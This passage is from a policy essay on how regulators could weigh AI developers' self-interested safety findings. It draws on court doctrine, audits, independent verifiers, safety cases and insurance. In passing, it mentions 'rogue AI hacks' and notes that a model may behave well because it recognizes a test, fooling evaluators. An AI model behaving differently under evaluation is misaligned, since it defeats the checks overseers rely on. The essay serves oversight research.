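The two sources of error also reinforce each other. The hypothetical developer from the previous section found that its model raised novices' success on a weapons-related task by 15 percentage points. Suppose its test is accurate only to within 10 points, and a gain of 20 points counts as significant under its framework. The true gain could then be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. A developer that would lose $400 million if it found the gain significant could plausibly say that it isn't. An outside evaluator would face the same range but have no reason to prefer the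 lower end. More accurate tests would narrow the range and leave less room for the developer's interest to affect the conclusion.

### What a regulator could observe from outside

Anyone who reads the documents can find some failures. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers and the MASK score by comparing published pages. A regulator with a few analysts could do this for every release, and could also record when each framework changed and which release followed.

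Outsiders also cannot see which model runs behind a product name, which tests a company ran but did not report, or when it would otherwise have started a training run. Outside evaluators can see more, but on terms the developer helps to set. METR had extensive access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that they rested partly on redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that, in its 2025 review of GPT-5, METR became more confident that its results were not misleading partly because of OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which are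 useful but still rely on the developer's word.

Disclosures of misbehavior are the hardest evidence for outsiders to interpret. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law did not cover OpenAI's July hack, so such disclosures may depend on a company's willingness to make them. Anthropic reported four incidents after searching 481 million transcripts. A company that reported none might have safer models, or might have searched less. If a regulator ranked developers by the number of incidents they disclose without knowing how thoroughly each had searched, it would reward those that searched least.

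## Applying the courts' tests to AI developers

A regulator reading a developer's safety report has much the same problem as a judge reading an insurer's claim file. The company would have lost money by reaching the opposite conclusion, and it chose most of the evidence. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) objects that the organizations building the models "are also deciding what counts as passing". Courts have several ways to review decisions made under this kind of conflict, and a regulator could apply any of them to an AI safety finding, but release decisions differ from benefit denials in ways that affect which methods make sense.

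### Limits of the analogy

Judges defer to plan administrators mainly because an employer's plan document gave them discretion. The people a dangerous model might harm never agreed to let its developer decide how much risk they should bear, and no one set up a trust on their behalf. The nearest equivalent to a plan document is a statute. A law that only makes a developer follow its own framework works much like a discretionary clause, since the company writes the standard and judges its own compliance. An elected legislature is a better source of authority than an employer's standard wording, but under *Glenn*, courts still scrutinize a conflicted trustee even when the person who appointed the trustee knew of the conflict.

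Wanda Glenn received a letter denying her claim, then appealed and sued. When a developer concludes that its model can't help attackers, nobody notifies the people who might die in a future attack on a hospital's computers. They can't challenge the decision in court beforehand, and afterward the victims may be unable to trace the harm to the model. Even HealthCare.gov customers, who know about their denials, appeal fewer than 1 percent of them. Checks on developers therefore have to start without a complaint from the people at risk.

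Courts can also correct many benefit errors, even if late. John McCauley got his benefits from First Unum thirteen years after he first claimed them. But no court can undo an epidemic, and a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Mistaken caution also does harm, because people who would have used the model for medical research or for their businesses have to wait. An eight-week delay is temporary, though.

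For a regulator, a developer's conflict of interest is mostly a reason to look further. A court usually reviews a closed file after the decision, while a regulator with the right powers can order another test before the release. Much of the disagreement in *Glenn* was about how far to trust a file that the judges could not add to. A regulator that can get better evidence has less need to guess at a developer's motives. It also has to defend its own decision, and under *State Farm* it would probably lose in court if it rejected a test result merely because the developer had a stake in it, without examining the data.

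### One finding under four rules

The hypothetical developer from the previous two sections reports that its model is below the danger threshold. The model raised novices' success on a harmless substitute for a weapons task by 15 percentage points, give or take 10, and the developer's framework treats a gain of 20 points as dangerous. A finding that the model was above the threshold would have set the developer back eight weeks and cost it $400 million. An official with the power to hold the release must decide how much weight to give the report.

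Under the *Glenn* method, the official asks whether a careful developer could have reached this conclusion and weighs the $400 million along with the other evidence. The official would check whether the staff who ran the test report to executives responsible for sales, whether their bonuses depend on the launch date, and how the company's earlier findings compared with outsiders' results on the same models. The official would also ask when the company settled on 20 points. Raising the line from 10 points after seeing early results would look like the convenient changes of course that troubled the Third Circuit in *Noga*. If the record shows nothing suspicious, the outcome is hard to predict, because a gain of 15 is close to the line and the Supreme Court never said how much a conflict should count on its own.

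*Halo* and the plumbers' pension case suggest asking instead whether the company explained itself. Its report would have to show why 20 points marks the danger line, how closely the substitute task resembles the real one, how many novices took part and how hard the staff tried to get useful help from the model. If the report gave only a conclusion, the official would ignore that conclusion and judge the raw results afresh. This rule takes little work to apply because a missing explanation is easy to see. But a company can satisfy the rule by writing more, and can choose which tests to write about.

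*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for selective reporting. Before testing, evaluators would record a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. They would document any later changes and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. The proposal covers outside evaluators, but a regulator could require the same of developers. A company that tried three substitute tasks could then no longer report only the one that showed a 15-point gain.

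Disqualification, the rule in *Tumey v. Ohio*, would give the company's finding no legal effect, however sound it was. The rule requires evidence only of the size and directness of the company's stake, and $400 million that goes straight to the decider easily meets that test. Replacing the company is harder, because an outside tester needs a version of the model without its safety filters, staff who know biology and a secure place to work. If few outsiders have all of these, disqualification could replace a biased measurement with a poor one. The official could instead treat the developer as a witness, accepting its test data but leaving the conclusion to someone else.

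Entire fairness, the Delaware standard, would make the company prove that both its process and its result were sound. The burden of proof alone could decide this case. The true gain could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, so the company cannot show that it is under 20 and the official cannot show that it is over 20. A larger test would help the company, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If the error was 10 points with 160 novices, it would be 4 points with 1,000, and a measured gain of 15 would then mean a true gain of at most 19. At $5,000 a participant, the larger test would cost $5 million, which is small compared with $400 million. A larger test would not correct for a substitute task that differs too much from the real one.

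The process half of the test would cover who designed the evaluation, when they designed it, and what the reviewers knew. In *Weinberger*, the shareholders' approval of Signal's purchase did not count because they had not seen an internal study. Similarly, an AI company might keep an earlier run with a gain of 24 points from its outside reviewers. Independent approval could restore deference if the reviewers saw everything and could refuse. However, *MFW* required approval from both an independent committee and the shareholders who would bear the loss, and the public cannot vote on a model's release. A developer's approval would have to come from a committee alone, which a controller can influence more easily than a shareholder vote. The company should therefore have to prove that its reviewers are independent, as *Zapata* requires, without the presumption in their favor that Delaware adopted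 in 2025.

### Why the direction of a finding matters

All four rules are ways of doubting a developer's claim that its model is safe. A claim that the model is dangerous deserves more trust, as the following calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose a developer calls 99 percent of safe models safe, but also calls 50 percent of unsafe models safe. An independent tester calls 95 percent of safe models safe and 10 percent of unsafe ones. Before any test, an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new model is safe, or odds of 4 to 1.

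A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a conclusion. It is the chance of hearing the statement if the conclusion is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the conclusion is false. When the developer says "safe," the ratio is 99 divided by 50, or about 2. When the tester says it, the ratio is 95 divided by 10, or 9.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by these ratios gives new odds of about 8 to 1 after the developer's statement and 38 to 1 after the tester's.

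| Who reports | Finding | Likelihood ratio for that finding | Chance the model is safe, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safe | 2.0 | 89% |
| Independent tester | Safe | 9.5 | 97% |
| Developer | Unsafe | 50 | 7% |
| Independent tester | Unsafe | 18 | 18% |

An "unsafe" verdict is stronger evidence from the developer than from the tester, because the developer almost never calls a safe model unsafe. Doing so would cost the company $400 million for nothing. Reliance Standard's own nurses were persuasive in *Noga* for a similar reason. If only one of the two calls the model unsafe, it probably is. The chance that it is safe falls to 31 percent if only the tester objects and to 43 percent if only the developer does.

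Those last two figures assume that the developer and the tester make their mistakes independently, which may not be true. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test could fool both. If every unsafe model that fooled the tester also fooled the developer, hearing "safe" from both would be no better evidence than hearing it from the tester alone.

How confident an official needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is as bad as delaying a safe one, the official should release whenever the model is more likely safe than not, so the starting estimate of 80 percent is enough. If a wrongful release is 20 times as bad, the chance that the model is safe has to exceed 20 in 21, or about 95 percent. A finding of "safe" raises the estimate to that level if it comes from the tester, but not if it comes from the developer. Because some AI accidents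 would be irreversible, a finding that would be enough to decide a benefits case may not be enough to justify releasing a model.

Nobody knows the real error rates, and the results depend heavily on them. If a developer called 90 percent of unsafe models safe, its "safe" verdict would raise the official's confidence only from 80 to about 81 percent. A developer may also benefit from issuing a warning, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. If it raised false alarms about 10 percent of safe models, a model it called unsafe would still have a 44 percent chance of being safe, and the tester's warning would be stronger evidence than the developer's. Estimating these rates would take repeated outside tests of the same models, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

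Justice Scalia argued in *Glenn* that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on who made it. That is nearly right for an official who can see all the evidence, because the official can judge the decision from the data. An official who sees only the conclusion has to consider who reached it. A company's stake in a decision should therefore matter less the more a regulator or its agents can see inside the company.

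### Audits with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, including the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company picked. With that access, an auditor of the hypothetical developer could find the unreported run with a gain of 24 points. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions change, for example when the company updates the model.

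Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1, the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend level 2, which needs more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An audit today therefore repeats some of the developer's errors. In the invented example, an auditor who relied entirely on the developer's test data might pass nearly half of the unsafe models, as the developer does.

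Developers know their models better than any auditor, and courts defer to plan administrators partly because of similar expertise. But that expertise helps the public only if the company reports what it knows. In the example, the developer's report of "safe" is weak evidence even though nobody understands the model better. An auditor can use the developer's expertise without accepting its conclusion, for instance by choosing the question and watching the developer's staff run the test.

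Companies also worry about their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry criticized a June 2026 draft federal bill for its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Financial auditors routinely handle confidential records, and Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing their methods, such as letting a few team members read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

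Developers can still withhold information from evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very short deadlines. They want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by holding information back. In most benefits cases, by contrast, an insurer's conflict usually does little to help a claimant who lacks evidence about it.

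In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. Embedded evaluators see far more than outsiders, but they work every day beside the people they are assessing. The Stanford professors on Oracle's committee had weaker ties to the directors they investigated, but a Delaware judge still declined to rely on the committee.

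Access and independence do not guarantee a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) concludes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Several contributors to the auditing proposal work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if governments adopted it. Their arguments about demand for audits therefore deserve close scrutiny, though they openly acknowledge that the higher levels don't yet exist.

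### Competing verifiers and who pays them

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do this checking in a licensed market. The state would set the safety outcomes, and private IVOs would work out how to measure them and compete for business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters expect private verifiers to keep up with the technology better than an agency could, and expect competition to maintain the quality of their work.

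Connecticut and California have gone furthest. Connecticut's pilot will approve up to five IVOs, and a university institute will evaluate whether to make the program permanent, according to Fathom, which campaigned for it. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets criteria for designating IVOs but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, does not require any developer to get an assessment. The software industry's trade association opposed the law for creating a separate California regime, while OpenAI supported it (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

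The essay in AI Frontiers criticizes the usual design because developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks had the same arrangement with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so securities backed by risky mortgages carried ratings they did not deserve.

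Shopping around for a verifier can make certificates less reliable even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five IVOs, as many as Connecticut may approve, each perform as well as the independent tester in the example, passing 10 percent of unsafe models. A developer with an unsafe model asks all five and publishes only a favorable result. The chance that all five catch the unsafe model is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so 41 percent of unsafe models get at least one certificate. A published pass would then raise an official's confidence from 80 to only 91 percent, barely better than the developer's own word. This assumes that the verifiers err independently, and the effect of shopping around would shrink if they all missed the same models. Requiring companies to register every assessment before it starts would largely solve the problem.

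Registration does nothing about verifiers who want to please a client. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. Developers would pay sliding-scale fees into it, and an administrator that neither developers nor IVOs control would choose and pay the IVO for each assessment. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto. The fund borrows from existing arrangements. Public companies pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. IVOs also could not sell advice to the companies they assess, a restriction that Congress placed on financial auditors in 2002.

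This comes close to the Gujarat package, which included random assignment and payment from a central pool. Kalkar and colleagues would also have an oversight body review randomly selected assessments, which was also part of that package. The money still comes from the industry, though, and a fund is safer if the law compels payment. Meta uses a trust it cannot revoke, initially with $130 million over six years, to finance the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board depends on Meta to add more. All four proposers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would benefit from a guaranteed source of money, so others should check their figures for the size of the fund.

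Even financially independent evaluators can be close to developers in other ways. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many share social circles and views about AI risk with developers' staff, which could create what critics quoted by Kalkar and colleagues call a "monoculture". A fund that pays evaluators well could bring in people from other fields, but that would take years.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the largest developers hire their own IVOs. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how independent IVOs are from the industry. Legislators would learn from these reports whether IVOs had lost their independence, as the rating agencies did, but probably only after people had relied on some weak assessments.

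### Safety cases

Instead of choosing a different tester, a regulator can require the developer to submit a safety case, which is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that they spread after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, when people questioned whether following fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about safety. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing, so the developer bears the burden of proof, as a conflicted party does in Delaware.

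The hypothetical developer's report says only that the model gained 15 points and the threshold is 20. A safety case would have to add several steps:

1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. A model that stays below the 20-point threshold cannot cause one by helping novices make weapons.
3. The substitute task shows how much the model would help with the real one.
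4. The model is below the threshold, allowing for error in the test.
5. It will stay below the threshold as people find better ways to use it.

The company's report addresses only part of the fourth step. In the case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. If the hypothetical developer expected such improvements to add 7 points, its model would reach 22 and fail. Buhl and colleagues also define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No test with novices could measure a probability that small, so the case has to depend mostly on the argument connecting the test to the risk.

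Requiring a safety case goes further than the laws that make companies follow their own frameworks, because the developer has to justify the framework too. It also uses the developer's expertise by letting the company choose the methods that suit its model. But the company writing the argument still has $400 million at stake, and a skilled writer can make a weak case look complete. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. They found little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

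The usefulness of a safety case therefore depends on whether its reviewer notices, for example, that the third step rests on one expert's opinion or that the first leaves out an obvious danger. Buhl and colleagues think developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to do this. A regulator with few experts would do better with a short case that makes its weakest step easy to see than with a thousand pages, as Oracle's 1,110-page report showed.

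### Making someone pay for the harm

The AI Frontiers essay, republished by the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. This would change the incentive, because an insurer that judged a model too leniently would lose its own money if the model caused harm. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would mostly be immune from such losses, so its main incentive to be strict would be the risk of losing its license.

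Insurers could encourage safety through prices. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this to car insurance, where discounts and advice from insurers lead people to drive more safely. Compulsory cover would also guarantee victims some compensation. An author at an AI insurance start-up, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, adds that insurers monitor their customers because they keep the savings from fewer accidents.

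Insurers pay only for harm the developer is legally responsible for, so the method needs clear liability rules. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's SB 53 does not focus on assigning liability to developers, unlike the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The *Financial Times* also reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit what they cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots (cited in Tech Policy Press, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

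CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes insurers' retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. An insurer of AI developers would need the same access as an auditor, so compulsory insurance would probably increase demand for audits rather than replace them.

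Insurance would give developers little reason to guard against rare disasters, which are also hard to price. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the law requires a policy that pays up to $20 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $20 million, so the premium reflects about 2 percent of the harm. If the insurer waived the whole premium in return for an eight-week delay, the hypothetical developer would save about $20 million and lose $400 million. Another insurer might put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and charge a hundredth as much, and neither has past claims to check its estimate against. Insurance would do more about frequent, moderate harms, for which insurers can collect data.

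Two proposals would extend the cover. One, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would have developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds as collateral, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a license. The interest investors demand would show how likely they think a disaster is, although they would have no more data than insurers.

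Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers compulsory fees based on how risky each one is. The government can pay for more damage than any insurer, and charging developers directly could influence their behavior. But someone would still have to set the fees without past claims to go on. Trout also concedes that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence, so the only useful protection against harm on that scale is to prevent it.

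Compulsory insurance would also bring back the conflict of interest that benefits law began with, because insurers would decide claims they have to pay. An insurer has good reason to press for safety before an accident, but after one it saves money by finding that the policy doesn't cover the damage. Victims would need courts to review denials closely, particularly if policies contained discretionary clauses.

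### Regulators with limits of their own

Each of these proposals relies on officials to license verifiers, read safety cases or set insurance terms, and those officials may not have enough staff. The June 2026 draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee the IVO program, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. That is a quarter of what the hypothetical developer would lose from one delay. Government agencies also struggle to match salaries at AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs need not be a government agency, which could protect it from salary caps and political changes.

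A small staff can deter false reports by checking only a sample of developers' findings, if the penalties are large enough. Suppose officials retest one release in five, about the rate of repeat measurements in Gujarat, and always catch a false report when they do. Only a penalty above $2 billion would deter a company that saves $400 million by reporting falsely and cares only about money. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for a knowingly false report is up to $1 million a day, so it would take at least 2,000 days to reach that sum. Being caught could also cost the company money through a suspended release or lost customers. If officials retested every release close to a threshold, a penalty slightly above $400 million would be enough for those releases.

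Officials also have interests, some of which favor leniency. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and states may want to keep AI companies and their taxes, as Delaware wants to keep corporations. Fear of blame favors strictness, since the public is more likely to remember a disaster that an official allowed than a useful model that an official delayed. An agency that feared blame would call too many safe models unsafe, so its warnings would deserve somewhat less weight, as a developer's reassurances do.

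An agency official still has less at stake than a developer. The official gains no revenue from a release, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Marshall v. Jerrico*, a remote institutional interest does not disqualify a decider. An agency also has to explain its decision to a court that reviews its reasons, while most developers today do not explain theirs to anyone who can overrule them.
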